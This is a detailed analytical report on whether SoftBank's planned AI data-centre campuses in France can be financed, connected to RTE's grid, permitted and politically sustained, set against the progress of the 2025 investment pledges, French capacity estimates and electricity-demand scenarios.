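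By that measure, SoftBank looked comfortable at the end of June, when the ratio was 13%. Goto called that level "even too safe". SoftBank had ¥2.3 trillion in cash and ¥1.5 trillion of bonds to repay over two years. Its holdings, minus debt, were worth a record ¥72.3 trillion.

By early August that last figure had dropped to about ¥58.3 trillion. It fell by ¥14 trillion in about five weeks, well over the roughly ¥8.5 trillion cost of the first French phase. SoftBank's wealth consists largely of its stakes in Arm and OpenAI, so its ability to borrow rises and falls with investors' opinion of AI.

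A rough calculation shows why SoftBank wants project companies to do the borrowing. The June figures imply net debt of about ¥11 trillion, which would have been around 16% of the holdings' August value. If SoftBank had borrowed the whole €45 billion itself, this ratio would have risen to about 25%, even if the French assets were worth what they cost. That would have taken SoftBank to its normal limit before it paid the $18.5 billion it had already committed elsewhere. Non-recourse loans to project companies do not count towards the ratio.

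SoftBank has made other very large promises. Its last payment to OpenAI, due in October, would bring its total investment there to $64.6 billion for about 13% of the company. It is also a partner in the $500 billion Stargate programme and the developer of the Ohio project. In July it announced SB Neo, an American business that would rent out AI computing and aims for 10 GW (Chiang, 2026, *SoftBank targets AI cloud market with 10GW US rental plan*). These commitments should not be added together, because SB Neo may rent space in SoftBank's own Ohio or Texas data centres, and partners and lenders will pay for much of the rest. But each needs some SoftBank equity, and they compete with the French project for financing from the same banks.

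OpenAI has first claim on SoftBank's cash. In March 2026, SoftBank arranged a $40 billion bridge loan (a short-term loan meant to be replaced with longer-term funding), mainly to pay for its OpenAI shares. It has to repay or refinance the loan by March 2027. It borrowed $10 billion of it on 1 July to make the second of three payments for the shares, according to SoftBank Group's *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026). SoftBank Group's *Financial Report 2026* (2026) lists ¥7.25 trillion of interest-bearing debt under current liabilities at the end of March for the group, including its subsidiaries.

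SoftBank has already met resistance from lenders this year. In April it sought a $10 billion loan against its OpenAI shares, but in May it cut the target to $6 billion because banks could not agree on what shares in a private company were worth. In July it returned to $10 billion and added its own guarantee, according to The Next Web's *SoftBank revives $10bn OpenAI-backed loan with a new sweetener for lenders* (2026). The Next Web's *SoftBank seeks a second $10bn loan against its OpenAI stake* reports that the loan closed on 6 August.

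Critics who cite the May setback as proof that SoftBank cannot raise money are therefore out of date. The rating agency S&P also returned SoftBank's outlook to stable by August, after lowering it to negative in March. The loan's terms are less encouraging, because SoftBank got the full sum only by accepting liability if the pledged shares proved insufficient. It hopes to avoid that kind of liability on data centres, but banks could ask for a similar guarantee in France if the tenant is weak or has signed for only part of the space.

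SoftBank kept borrowing through August. It sought another $10 billion loan, partly to repay the bridge loan, and considered selling $10 billion to $20 billion in bonds, according to Outlook Business. It also planned a record ¥1 trillion bond sale to ordinary Japanese investors.

On 10 November SoftBank reported a loss of ¥1.115 trillion, or about $7 billion, for the three months to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. By then its shares had more than halved from their June peak, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). Goto, who in August had wondered aloud whether SoftBank should invest more, now said it was not the time to invest aggressively. He pointed to falling share prices and wider credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay. Wider spreads would make loans for the French projects more expensive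 even if SoftBank's own finances held up.

About $3.7 billion of the loss came from changes to SoftBank's orders of power-generation equipment for American data centres. SoftBank had rushed to secure scarce machinery and was reassessing its choices. The French sites would draw on the public grid and should not need such equipment, so this part of the loss slightly strengthens the case for building in France.

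SoftBank also made some progress there. Goto said in August that the company had secured 1 GW of power for Le Bosquel. On the day of the quarterly loss, the Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported in a one-line item, *软银在法国获得1.3吉瓦数据中心项目的快速通道地位* (2026), that SoftBank had won fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in France. The item gave no location, and 1.3 GW does not match the capacity first announced for either Le Bosquel or Bouchain. These steps make the sites more attractive to tenants and banks, but neither announcement named a customer or a lender.

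SoftBank can probably still fund its own share of the first phase. Equity of €9 billion over five years would be modest for a company that invested $44 billion in its last financial year. The other €36 billion in that example would have to come from lenders, who will want to see a lease.

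## How much of France's pledged data-centre capacity gets built?

Even with tenants and loans in place, SoftBank would have to build far faster than the whole French industry has so far. France's commercial data centres grew from 484 MW in 2022 to 714 MW in 2024, or about 115 MW a year, according to *Baromètre 2025*, an EY study for the trade association France Datacenter. SoftBank would have to add more than 600 MW a year to finish its first phase by 2031.

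### How much capacity France already has

Published figures for French data-centre capacity differ by a factor of two. Schneider Electric, SoftBank's partner at Dunkirk, told the Financial Times that France had about 1.5 GW at the end of 2025. The Senate committee paper *Encadrer l’implantation des centres de données sur le territoire français* (2026) gives 715 MW. Building the 10 GW pledged in 2026 would multiply French capacity nearly eightfold by Schneider's figure, or fifteenfold by the Senate's.

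The Senate's figure is almost identical to EY's for 2024, so it is probably the same estimate, and it was more than a year old when the committee used it. EY excludes data centres that companies run for their own use. It also averages capacity over the year, which understates the year-end total in a market growing this fast. Capacity in Paris rose by 40% during 2024 to 683 MW, nearly EY's average for the whole country. EY estimates that the Paris region has 75–80% of the national market, which suggests that France had 850 to 910 MW at the end of that year.

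Electricity use offers a rough check on capacity. EGE reports an RTE estimate that French data centres consume about 10 terawatt-hours a year, an average draw of about 1.1 GW. Capacity figures often cover only the servers, but even with cooling included, 715 MW of servers could hardly draw that much running at full load all year. Schneider's 1.5 GW fits better, and ActuIA cites a similar figure from the research firm Synergy, 1.6 GW at the end of 2024.

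Counts of the buildings also differ. The Senate took its figure of 300 from the economy ministry, while Ademe, the state environment agency, counts more than 350, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026). Chatelain's 352 is close to Ademe's figure. If the extra sites are mostly small, they add little capacity.

### What became of the 2025 pledges

The Emirati fund, Brookfield and Fluidstack together promised about €80 billion in 2025, most of the money companies pledged for French data centres that year. The table shows each project's progress as of its latest dated record.

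| Project | Announced | Permitted | Under construction | Operating | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX and partners, Fouju | 2025, within a pledge of about €50bn | First phase, July and August 2026 | Start planned for September 2026 | Planned for early 2028 | No |
| MGX and partners, second site | June 2026, about €7.5bn | Site still to be chosen in June 2026 | No | No date | No |
| Brookfield and Data4, Escaudain | Late 2025, €5bn | Site secured | No start date given | First power expected in 2029 | No |
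| Fluidstack | 2025, €10bn | – | – | – | Yes, by June 2026 |

Fouju, a village of 650 people, is where Emirati money has come closest to producing a data centre. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* reported that the Emirati fund promised in February 2025 to back a gigawatt-scale campus. By May the partners had chosen the Paris region and planned to start building in the second half of 2026 and begin operating in 2028, according to RCR Wireless' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners*.

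They were still on that timetable at the end of the summer. According to the *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026) from Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the local association of councils, officials granted environmental permits on 29 July 2026 and a building permit for the first phase on 28 August, and the partners planned to start work in September and open three data centres in early 2028. Under the January grid agreement, RTE is to supply 240 MW by the end of 2027 and 700 MW by the end of 2029, with a design that allows for 1,400 MW later (RTE, 2026).

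Fouju also has a named customer, unlike SoftBank's French sites. Mistral reserved up to 200 MW in June, possibly most of the first 240 MW. The reservation gives the first buildings a use, but it is weaker evidence of demand than a lease with an independent tenant, because Mistral owns part of the venture.

The opening date looks tight. Archaeologists had 15 hectares of the site to excavate between May and the end of 2026. The calendar lists September 2026 as the start of works, but its heading puts the first-phase works in 2027 and 2028, so the main construction may have little more than a year before the opening. Spending had barely begun in June, when the French construction group Eiffage won a contract for the substation and shared infrastructure. Clemessy's *Campus AI* (2026) puts the contract at more than €120 million, about 1.4% of the €8.5 billion the partners had announced for the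 campus.

That €8.5 billion is a small part of the €50 billion Emirati pledge. Even with the €7.5 billion for a second site, the partners have assigned only about €16 billion to particular campuses, roughly a third of the total. *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report in Terra Daily, nevertheless describes Fouju as a €50 billion project.

Bloomberg reported in June that the project's planned capacity had doubled to 3 GW. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) makes clear that this is the partners' goal for the whole country, not just the Fouju campus. Fouju's connection is still limited to 1.4 GW, so more than half of the 3 GW depends on land that the partners had not yet chosen.

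Brookfield is further behind. Its subsidiary Data4 revealed the Escaudain project at the end of 2025, when it began exclusive talks with the local authority, and confirmed it in June 2026, according to Telecompaper. The project's €5 billion cost is a quarter of what Brookfield pledged in February 2025. If the first power arrives in 2029 as expected, the site's first servers will start working four years after the pledge. Brookfield has a second large project nearby at Cambrai, where EY expected 400 MW by 2030 and 1,000 MW eventually. EGE lists Brookfield's investment as "en cours" (under way) but does not specify what work has started.

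Fluidstack's withdrawal removed about a tenth of the data-centre money pledged in 2025. Bloomberg did not report why the company withdrew. The withdrawal supports the critics more directly than any of the delays, because a delayed data centre may still open.

### Delays outside the AI pledges

An older project shows that even a company with plenty of money can be slow to build. Microsoft announced a €2 billion data centre in Alsace in mid-2024. Two years later, Telecompaper's *Microsoft makes progress with EUR 2 bln data centre project in Alsace* reported that the project had just obtained a favourable opinion from the public inquiry, despite opposition from environmental activists and some residents. The prefect (the state's local representative) still had to examine the plans.

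Administrative hurdles also delayed Telehouse by two years. Neither case is unusual. According to the Senate committee, building and environmental permits normally take two to three years, and a grid connection takes five to seven. Loupia (2026) reported on the French technology site Clubic that operators in the most congested parts of the Paris region can wait up to nine years for a connection. "Phantom" projects that may never be built can hold up others in the queue.

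Bloomberg also gave no cause for the failure of GlobalFoundries' chip investment, but the French state had offered large subsidies, so a shortage of public support is an unlikely explanation. The failure is a poor guide to data centres, because a chip maker sells into a different market and needs a much more specialised factory.

Stargate UK, which OpenAI paused over electricity prices and regulation, is a closer comparison. France has a clear advantage on electricity prices, but the British case shows that a company can stop a project after a government has celebrated it, and that the investment announced alongside it can also fail to materialise.

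These cases weaken the idea that foreign investors' money is the main problem. Permits and grid connections held up Telehouse and Microsoft, while Fluidstack and GlobalFoundries dropped or stalled their plans for reasons they may not have made public. A French government can shorten permit and grid delays by changing its procedures, but it has much less influence over companies' decisions to drop or stall their plans.

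### What counts as carrying out a pledge?

The share of Choose France pledges that companies have carried out depends heavily on how "carried out" is defined. Macron described €87 billion as "confirmed, delivered", but that figure equals the total announced, so it cannot serve as a completion rate. For it to be accurate, every investor since 2018 would have had to spend exactly what it promised, including those that had pledged only a year before.

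For data centres, the government gave a more precise figure: 11 of 13 companies, about 85%, had secured a site. That is an achievement, since a developer cannot apply for most permits without land. But the figure counts every company equally, however much it pledged, and a company needs only one site to be included. MGX would count because of its site at Fouju, although it has chosen no location for most of its €50 billion.

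Stricter tests give much lower results. Among the projects in the table, only the first phase at Fouju had its building permit by the end of August 2026, and none had opened. This is partly because the projects are recent. A large data centre announced in February 2025 would normally still be waiting for permits in late 2026. A completion rate for the 2025 pledges will mean little before about 2030.

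A fairer assessment would track each yearly round of pledges for five or six years and compare the money spent and the capacity in service with the original announcement. It would also separate factories and warehouses from data centres. A logistics company can open a warehouse without waiting years for a high-voltage line, so a good record at earlier summits would be weak evidence that SoftBank will deliver. The government and its critics have each chosen evidence that suits them. Officials count secured sites, which come early in a project, while critics cite projects that collapsed without counting those that went ahead.

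### SoftBank's three sites

SoftBank's sites were less far along than Fouju by the autumn of 2026, which is natural because SoftBank had announced its plan only in May.

**Le Bosquel.** On 17 August, RTE and the project company for SoftBank's 1 GW campus at Le Bosquel asked the CNDP, the national commission that oversees public consultation on large projects, to appoint a supervisor for the project's consultation. The commission named two on 2 September (*Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1*, 2026). According to training material from Cerdd, a sustainable-development centre in northern France, a developer cannot file its first permit application until the consultation is complete, the supervisors have published their report and the developer has published its reply. SoftBank therefore had no building permit in early September and could not yet apply for one.

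The consultation at Fouju opened in October 2025, the building permit followed ten and a half months later, and the partners plan to open the first buildings about a year and a half after that. If the consultation at Le Bosquel opened before the end of 2026 and the project kept to Fouju's timetable, its first buildings could be ready in early 2029. SoftBank would then have about two years to complete the site by 2031. At the pace the Senate committee describes as normal, the permits alone could take until 2029.

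The EGE students write that Sesterce, SoftBank's minority partner there, has gone into receivership, a court-supervised procedure for companies that cannot pay their debts. This needs better confirmation, because their report is unreliable on individual projects. For example, it puts Fouju at about €1 billion, while the partners put it at €8.5 billion. Even if Sesterce is in receivership, SoftBank could continue as majority owner, though it might have to replace Sesterce's money and local knowledge.

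EDF announced SoftBank as "Preferred Bidder No. 1" for the 400 MW data centre at Bouchain, which suggests that EDF kept at least one other bidder in reserve. The site, a former power station, already has a high-voltage connection. Laurent Bataille, Schneider's head of Europe, told the Financial Times that SoftBank could use this connection to shorten procedures that can otherwise take close to a decade. Bouchain could therefore get power fastest of the three sites, but at its announced size it would provide only about an eighth of the first phase's capacity.

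**Dunkirk.** SoftBank's planned data centre is at Loon-Plage. Ministère de la ville et du logement's *Arrêté du 8 février 2026* (2026) authorises a 400,000-volt substation and new power lines there and in three neighbouring towns, under an exception to the law that protects the coast. Ministers signed it almost two months before Macron met Son in Tokyo, so they can hardly have had SoftBank's plan in mind. The substation may help any large user in the port, but it is not evidence of progress on SoftBank's data centre.

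In June, neither RTE nor EDF had publicly confirmed a connection schedule for the three sites, according to ActuIA. Eastmoney reported in November that 1.3 GW had fast-track status, which was a step forward for at least one project. But this status concerns the preparations and does not replace a building permit.

### Had construction begun by July?

On 15 June, The Next Web wrote of Macron's plans that "the construction is what is still to come". But its 24 July article on Macron and Modi said that France "has construction underway at identified sites with EDF as energy partner".

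The June description was more accurate for the largest projects. EDF had only named SoftBank as preferred bidder at Bouchain, and SoftBank had not yet requested a consultation at Le Bosquel. It was too early to describe even Fouju as under construction. In July, Eiffage had the substation contract there, but archaeologists were still digging at the site and the developers had neither their environmental permits nor their building permit. Officials issued the first of these permits five days after the article appeared.

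Nebius's data centre at Béthune lends some support to the July version. The company planned to open it in a former Bridgestone factory by the end of 2026, so work must have been well advanced by the summer. Reusing an industrial building probably helped. The project shows that a foreign company can build quickly in France, but at 240 MW it is a twentieth of the size of SoftBank's full plan.

### What could be running by 2030?

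Even before SoftBank's announcement, forecasters expected much less capacity than the pledges imply. In June 2025, four months after Macron announced €109 billion of investment, EY predicted that commercial capacity would reach 2.2 to 2.3 GW in 2030 and 4 to 4.3 GW in 2035. The Senate paper gives a lower figure for 2035, suggesting that the 52 projects in development in February 2026 could bring France to 2.3 GW. SoftBank's 3.1 GW would exceed EY's forecast for the entire commercial market in 2031.

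Both forecasts predate SoftBank's plan, so they may prove too low. But EY made its forecast after the first round of pledges and still assumed that only two-fifths of Brookfield's Cambrai campus would be built by 2030.

The companies' own plans for 2030 also total only about 1.2 GW, compared with the roughly 10 GW that companies pledged in 2026. Fouju should have a 700 MW connection by then and Nebius its 240 MW, Verne and Ardian plan to have 250 MW, and Phoenix has committed money to 18 MW. EY's 400 MW for Cambrai would raise the total to 1.6 GW. These are nominal capacities, which customers may take years to fill with computers. If the first four projects each ran two years late, as Telehouse's has, they would provide only about 0.5 GW by the end of 2030.

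SoftBank makes the biggest difference to the total. Excluding SoftBank and smaller projects, France would have about 3 GW in 2031, twice Schneider's figure for 2025, if the other developers kept to their dates. Completing SoftBank's first phase would raise that to about 6 GW. Le Bosquel and Bouchain, at their announced sizes, would provide less than half of the increase, and the rest depends mainly on Dunkirk.

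## Can the sites get electricity, permits and lasting political support?

A data centre that needs more than about 40 MW usually has to connect to RTE's high-voltage network, and the connection can take much longer than construction. Amazon says a grid connection in Europe can take up to seven years, while building a data centre takes about two, according to *Data centers, mirrors of the tensions in the digital world* (2026), an industry overview by the consultancy Sia Partners.

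### From first request to first power

A developer can start by asking RTE for an exploratory study, which gives a rough cost and date within six weeks and commits neither side. The first compulsory step is a "technical and financial proposal", in which RTE describes the connection it would build, the most it would charge and how long the work would take. The developer pays €42,000 to request one and must prove that it controls the land before it can sign, according to RTE's *La consommation d'électricité* (2025). If it accepts within three months, it joins the queue and gets a grid reservation, which means RTE has to keep the capacity for it.

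At that stage the developer usually has no building permit and may have no lender or tenant. RTE then carries out detailed studies and seeks permits for its lines and substations, while the developer seeks permits for the site. Once both have their permits, they sign a connection agreement, which fixes the price and allows RTE to order equipment and begin work. They sign two more contracts, on grid access and on operating the connection, before RTE switches on the power, and the first servers may start months later.

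The wait is long because most of these steps come one after another. RTE can't start work until the developer has its building permit. A new line may have to cross roads, farmland or housing, which requires more permits, and if the regional network is full, RTE has to reinforce that too. A normal connection already takes five to seven years, so a problem with one step is enough to extend it to the eight years Telehouse described.

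The queue adds to the delay because RTE has served developers in the order in which they accepted its proposals, so a stalled project can hold up one that is ready to build. A developer can suspend its project for up to two years without losing its place. In early 2025, fewer than 15% of the projects with reserved capacity had a signed connection agreement, according to RTE's *Raccordement de l'industrie* (2025). Those projects include factories and hydrogen plants as well as data centres.

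### How the fast track saves time

The energy regulator, CRE, approved the fast-track procedure in May 2025. The table compares it with an ordinary connection, using the terms in CRE's *Délibération n°2025-120* (2025).

| | Ordinary connection | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Site | The developer chooses | The state chooses, close to a 400,000-volt line |
| Reservation | Starts when the developer accepts RTE's proposal | RTE can hold the capacity for up to a year before anyone picks a developer |
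| First payment | €42,000 | 30% of the connection cost |
| Building permit | The developer must show progress to keep its place | Due within 16 months of signing |
| Time to connect | Five to seven years | Three to four years |

Part of the time saved comes from choosing sites that need only a short new line. RTE also orders studies, equipment and work early, because the developer's deposit covers some of the risk. It supplies full power before it has finished reinforcing the wider network, by running existing lines in ways that may cost more. The developer pays an extra charge for this.

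RTE may also be able to give these sites a temporary supply. *Délibération n°2026-55* (2026), from the regulator CRE, backed a draft order that would let RTE tap an existing 400,000-volt line for up to 240 MW, for three years or in some cases five. The rules normally forbid such taps, which make power cuts more likely and maintenance harder to plan. The limit matches the 240 MW that RTE has promised Fouju by the end of 2027, so the campus may well open on a temporary connection.

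A developer that doesn't get its permit within 16 months of signing its agreement can lose its capacity. Fouju's backers got theirs in about seven months. If SoftBank signed the same kind of agreement for Le Bosquel by August 2026, when it said it had secured the power, it would need its permit by December 2027 at the latest. It could meet that deadline at Fouju's pace, but not if permitting took the usual two to three years. The deadline is probably less strict than it looks, because CRE told RTE to make allowance for developers whose permits are late through no fault of their own.

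The first five fast-track sites add up to 3.8 GW, well short of the total that companies announced in 2026. At Dunkirk, the initial 700 MW is less than half of the 1.7 GW that SoftBank would probably need there. Eastmoney reported 1.3 GW of fast-track capacity in November, but that may not have been for Dunkirk and would still be too little.

### What the 2026 law adds

The simplification law of May 2026 deals mainly with permits. It helps with planning documents and protected species, and Anthony Tchakerian, a co-founder of Sesterce, told the Financial Times that it should also limit the number of legal appeals. He stands to gain from the change, but limiting appeals matters because even a weak case can delay a project until the courts have heard it, and lenders may prefer to wait for the outcome.

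Under the bill as it stood in early 2026, a large data centre would get these advantages only if the government named it a "project of major national interest" by decree. To qualify, a project had to be especially important for digital technology, the environment or national sovereignty. Philippe Latombe wanted to reserve the status for European companies, but parliament left it open to all companies.

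The law can also move a project up the queue for a grid connection, but RTE still has to build the line. The law will therefore help most where the grid is already strong and permits take longer than the connection, as at Bouchain, which is already connected.

### Fifteen gigawatts on paper

The National Assembly inquiry found that developers had reserved almost 15 GW for data centres, or 24% of the 61.4 GW capacity of France's nuclear fleet. RTE's *Tableau de bord de suivi de l'électrification* (2026) gives 14 GW for the end of 2025, with about 7 GW due to enter service by 2030. Sia Partners put the total at 4.5 GW in September 2024, so it roughly tripled in little more than a year.

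If all 14 GW ran at 90% of capacity, data centres would use about 110 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, a quarter of what France consumes today. RTE doesn't expect anything close to that, because data centres have so far used very little of the capacity they reserve. It has connected eight to its network since 2016, with contracts for 800 MW. At the end of 2024 they were drawing at most 120 MW, or 15%, as RTE reported. (Chatelain's report gives 612 MW for the eight large data centres on the high-voltage grid, perhaps because it uses a later date or a different measure.)

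The newest sites use even less. RTE made 630 MW available to data centres between 2022 and 2025, and those it connected from 2022 to 2024 peaked at 35 MW in 2024.

Some of the gap should close with time, because developers reserve the power a campus will need when full, and RTE says filling one takes about ten years. But some of the capacity will never be used. RTE has found developers reserving power in several places for a single project. They have little reason not to, since €42,000 is about €3 for every million euros that SoftBank expects to spend on a gigawatt. A reservation also makes a site more valuable, which attracts property companies that may never run a data centre.

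Unused reservations of grid capacity force RTE either to build lines for demand that may not appear or to turn away customers while its existing lines have room. RTE calls the second problem "contractual" saturation.

CRE responded by letting grid operators take back capacity that a customer doesn't use. The decision dates from December 2024, according to CRE (2026), and operators have applied it since the summer of 2025. According to Sia Partners, a customer can either take its full capacity at once, in which case RTE may cut it after five years to match actual use, or commit to a gradual increase over at most ten years, with a target for each stage.

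RTE reports that in 2025 the rule reduced the total connection capacity of data centres on the lower-voltage network run by Enedis, where most French data centres connect. The rule will work more slowly on the largest sites. A campus that takes its full capacity in 2028 could leave most of it unused until 2033.

RTE also wants to replace "first come, first served" with "first ready, first served", and to assess each project's progress on permits and financing. The electricity industry association UFE supports special treatment for fast-track sites and essential public services, but otherwise opposes ranking customers by type. Its opposition makes it harder to put a factory ahead of a data centre, or a French data centre ahead of a foreign one.

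### How much power would SoftBank use?

SoftBank's 3.1 GW first phase would use about 27 TWh a year at full load, and the full 5 GW plan would use about 44 TWh. RTE projects that all of France's dedicated data centres will use 21 to 32 TWh in 2035. (Dedicated sites exclude server rooms in companies' own offices.) On these figures, the first phase alone would take up most of RTE's projection, and the full plan would exceed it.

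No data centre runs at full load all year, however, and the result depends heavily on the load one assumes.

| Average load | First phase (3.1 GW) | Full plan (5 GW) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 TWh | 44 TWh |
| 90%, RTE's figure for the theoretical maximum | 24 TWh | 39 TWh |
| 33%, a rough average for France today | 9 TWh | 15 TWh |
| 20%, RTE's assumption for large sites in 2030 | 5 TWh | 9 TWh |

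The 33% comes from dividing actual consumption by Schneider's estimate of 1.5 GW of capacity. French data centres used 4.3 TWh in 2024, up 7% in a year, according to *La consommation d'électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026) by SDES, the environment ministry's statistics office. The 10 TWh that the EGE students cited is the top of a range that also includes companies' own server rooms.

The 20% figure assumes young data centres, since most of the large sites running in 2030 will have opened only a few years earlier. It would be too low for SoftBank in 2035 if the company finds tenants. RTE's experience so far is probably mostly with data centres that rent space to many customers and fill up gradually. A company that leases a whole building for AI has spent far more on chips than on the building, and it loses money whenever the chips are idle. At an average load of 60%, SoftBank's first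 phase would use about 16 TWh a year, half of RTE's higher projection for all French data centres.

RTE made its projection five months before SoftBank announced its plan, but RTE already knew of Le Bosquel as a fast-track site, so it may have counted part of this demand. If SoftBank built and filled everything it planned, either the projection would be too low or many other developers would have to drop out.

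RTE expects many projects to drop out or run late. In its faster scenario, about 60% of the large data-centre capacity due before 2030, or 4.3 GW, enters service on time. In the slower one, about 30%, or 2.4 GW, does. These scenarios lead to the 32 and 21 TWh in 2035. RTE also tested a case in which companies abandon almost all their projects, for example because an AI bubble bursts, local authorities impose moratoriums or other European countries make better offers.

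Even in the slower scenario, RTE would have to connect data centres about three times as fast as it did between 2022 and 2025.

### Is nuclear power an advantage Macron controls?

France has plenty of electricity for now. Consumption was flat in 2025 at 451 TWh, about 6% below its level in 2014–2019, according to RTE. The country exports more than 90 TWh a year, so it could supply SoftBank's first phase at full load and still export more than 60 TWh.

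Electricity exports cut France's energy bill by €5 billion in 2024, according to RTE's *Bilan prévisionnel 2025-2035* (2025), or roughly €55 per megawatt-hour. At that price, diverting 27 TWh to data centres would forgo about €1.5 billion a year in export revenue. The data centres' electricity bills would make up for this loss unless EDF charged them less than it charges buyers abroad.

The surplus could disappear in the 2030s. If France met its climate and industrial targets, annual consumption would rise by 135 TWh in ten years, which is more than the country exports today. Most of the increase would come from electric cars, hydrogen and industry, and only about a fifth from data centres. France would then need much more generation, but in March 2025 the government was aiming to start the first new reactor in 2038, seven years after SoftBank's first phase is due to be complete. Until then,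 extra low-carbon power has to come mostly from wind, solar and better use of the existing reactors.

In 2022 fewer of France's nuclear reactors were available than usual, gas was expensive and drought had reduced hydroelectric output. The average wholesale price of electricity rose from €109 to more than €276 per megawatt-hour. A long contract with EDF offers some protection. Data4 has a 12-year contract that gives it a 40 MW share of the nuclear fleet, though it also shares some of the cost and risk with EDF. The contract should supply about 230 gigawatt-hours a year, according to Power Technology. That is about two-thirds of what 40 MW of continuous output would provide, so a data centre that runs day and night would still need other power.

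A national electricity surplus also doesn't help a site that can't connect to the grid. Six large data centres in the Paris region were connected to the high-voltage network at the end of 2025, according to RTE (2026), and the region is running short of land and grid capacity. RTE plans to spend up to €6 billion there over 15 years, though much of that is for replacing old cables and protecting substations from floods.

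Low-carbon power is harder to deliver around the port of Fos, near Marseille. A diagram from CNDP (2025) shows that some of the extra capacity there depends on generating more electricity from the region's fossil-fuelled power stations, even after RTE has reinforced the network. A data centre that relied on this capacity would have a weaker claim to be low-carbon than one at Dunkirk, which has a nuclear power station nearby.

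RTE has planned new infrastructure for ten industrial areas. It aimed to have the Dunkirk infrastructure ready by 2028 and began preparing the ground for a new substation there in early 2025. The date for the Valenciennes area, which includes Escaudain and Bouchain, is 2030, and RTE will start building only when companies commit to their projects. RTE (2026) applies a similar condition to early work on 400,000-volt lines in some areas. This protects consumers from paying for unused lines, but it can leave RTE and developers waiting for each other, because a developer finds it hard to sign a tenant without a date for power and can't commit much to RTE without a tenant.

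Data centres compete with factories more for this capacity than for the electricity itself. The CNDP diagram shows that the prefect ranks projects when an area is short of capacity and at least one of them would wait more than five years. Data centres then compete with industry, transport, hospitals and new housing.

On fast-track sites, the state has largely decided in advance who gets grid capacity. RTE sets the capacity aside, and a factory that has not yet signed for its own connection must take what is left. RTE describes this as handing out "a rare public good". The National Assembly inquiry considered local congestion and conflicts with industry a more serious risk than a national shortage.

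Macron's advantage is therefore real, but it depends as much on the grid as on the reactors. Many European countries would struggle to find 27 TWh of low-carbon power for one investor. The French state controls who gets a grid connection in three or four years, and it can offer only a limited number of them.

### Water, farmland and noise

EDF's Stéphane Raison says in the company's magazine (EDF, 2025) that data companies see France as an "electric paradise". He adds that nothing will get done without the areas that host the new sites. Local authorities can refuse to sell land or grant permission, and the state needs their agreement before it uses the new law to change their planning documents.

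Water worries many residents, although French data centres use little of it. They consumed 681,000 cubic metres in 2023, or 0.02% of the water withdrawn for economic activity, according to *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires économiques* (Chaize, 2026). Operators in the United States often cool their data centres by evaporating water, which saves electricity, while French operators have cheaper electricity and mostly use that.

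Estimates from other countries can therefore mislead. Sia Partners cites an American figure of 25.5 million litres of water a year for a 1 MW data centre. Applied to the 715 MW that the Senate committee counted in France, that figure gives about 18 million cubic metres, some 27 times the amount recorded for French data centres. Even if data centres used 32 TWh in 2035 and as much water per unit of electricity as now, they would account for only about 0.15% of national water use. A large campus could still strain a small local supply in a dry summer.

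From January 2027, data centres will also have to meet environmental targets, including on water, to keep a reduced rate of electricity tax. Those above 1 MW must reuse their waste heat unless they can show that this is impractical. A site in the Paris suburbs can heat flats, but Fouju, with only 650 inhabitants, has few homes to heat.

The objection about land is stronger. The National Assembly inquiry named the loss of farmland among the problems at Fouju, along with fumes from backup generators, refrigerant leaks and local heating of the air. Former industrial sites such as Bouchain and Escaudain avoid much of the conflict over land, and Raison told the Financial Times that EDF does not work in farming or nature areas, but the government has also chosen sites beyond EDF's.

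Noise depends on the cooling equipment, the generators and the distance to the nearest houses, so residents need detailed plans, not national figures, to judge it.

Residents are also weighing these costs against a small number of permanent jobs. The inquiry's estimate is a few dozen for every 100 MW, and SoftBank's promise of 400 jobs at Le Bosquel equals 40 per 100 MW. A factory on the same land might employ far more people, which gives a mayor a practical reason to wait for one instead.

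Supporters reply that France already depends on data centres, many of them abroad. More than half of the electricity behind French digital use is consumed in other countries, mostly ones with more polluting power, according to the Groupe de travail numérique (2026), a working group set up at the government's initiative. This is a good argument for building enough data centres to meet French demand, but a weaker one for a campus that will mainly serve foreign customers, and it is not a reason for any particular village to host one.

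### After Macron

By the time Macron leaves office in spring 2027, Fouju should have builders on site. Le Bosquel will probably still lack a building permit, which would come that autumn if the project moves at Fouju's pace.

Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026) reported on 4 December that candidates broadly agree France must prepare for the upheaval AI will bring, but disagree on how to achieve technological sovereignty and on Europe's role in it. Their parties' records in parliament give some idea of how they might treat data centres, though a candidate may differ from their party.

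- The National Rally, which likes faster permits but not foreign money, could keep Macron's procedures and favour French owners.
- On the left, Arnaud Saint-Martin of La France insoumise favours state planning, and Cyrielle Chatelain, a Green, has called for an immediate moratorium on projects that benefit non-European companies, which would directly threaten SoftBank's plan.
- Patrick Chaize, of the conservative party Les Républicains, wants to leave the rules alone so that investors know where they stand. In February 2026 his Senate committee rejected a bill that would have added new taxes on data centres.
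- Macron's own centrist camp is not united either, as Latombe's stand on the simplification law showed.

Much of the "Notre-Dame method" no longer depends on Macron. The simplification law will stay in force unless parliament changes it, CRE has approved the fast track, and civil servants run the task force that helps investors. RTE can't simply withdraw from a grid agreement it has signed. A new government would find it difficult and expensive to stop a project that has both its permits and its grid connection.

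Projects at an earlier stage are more exposed to a change of president. The government chooses the fast-track sites, decides which projects are of major national interest and instructs the prefects. A president who disliked SoftBank's plan could slow it down by leaving these powers unused, without repealing anything. Investors who relied on direct help from Macron's office may also lose it under a successor with other priorities.

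The electricity surplus gives any successor government a reason to keep supporting data centres. EDF needs customers because French consumption is flat and many of the hydrogen and industrial projects that were supposed to use the power are running late. A government that turned data centres away would have to find other buyers or keep exporting the surplus.

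## Who will own, use and profit from the computing capacity?

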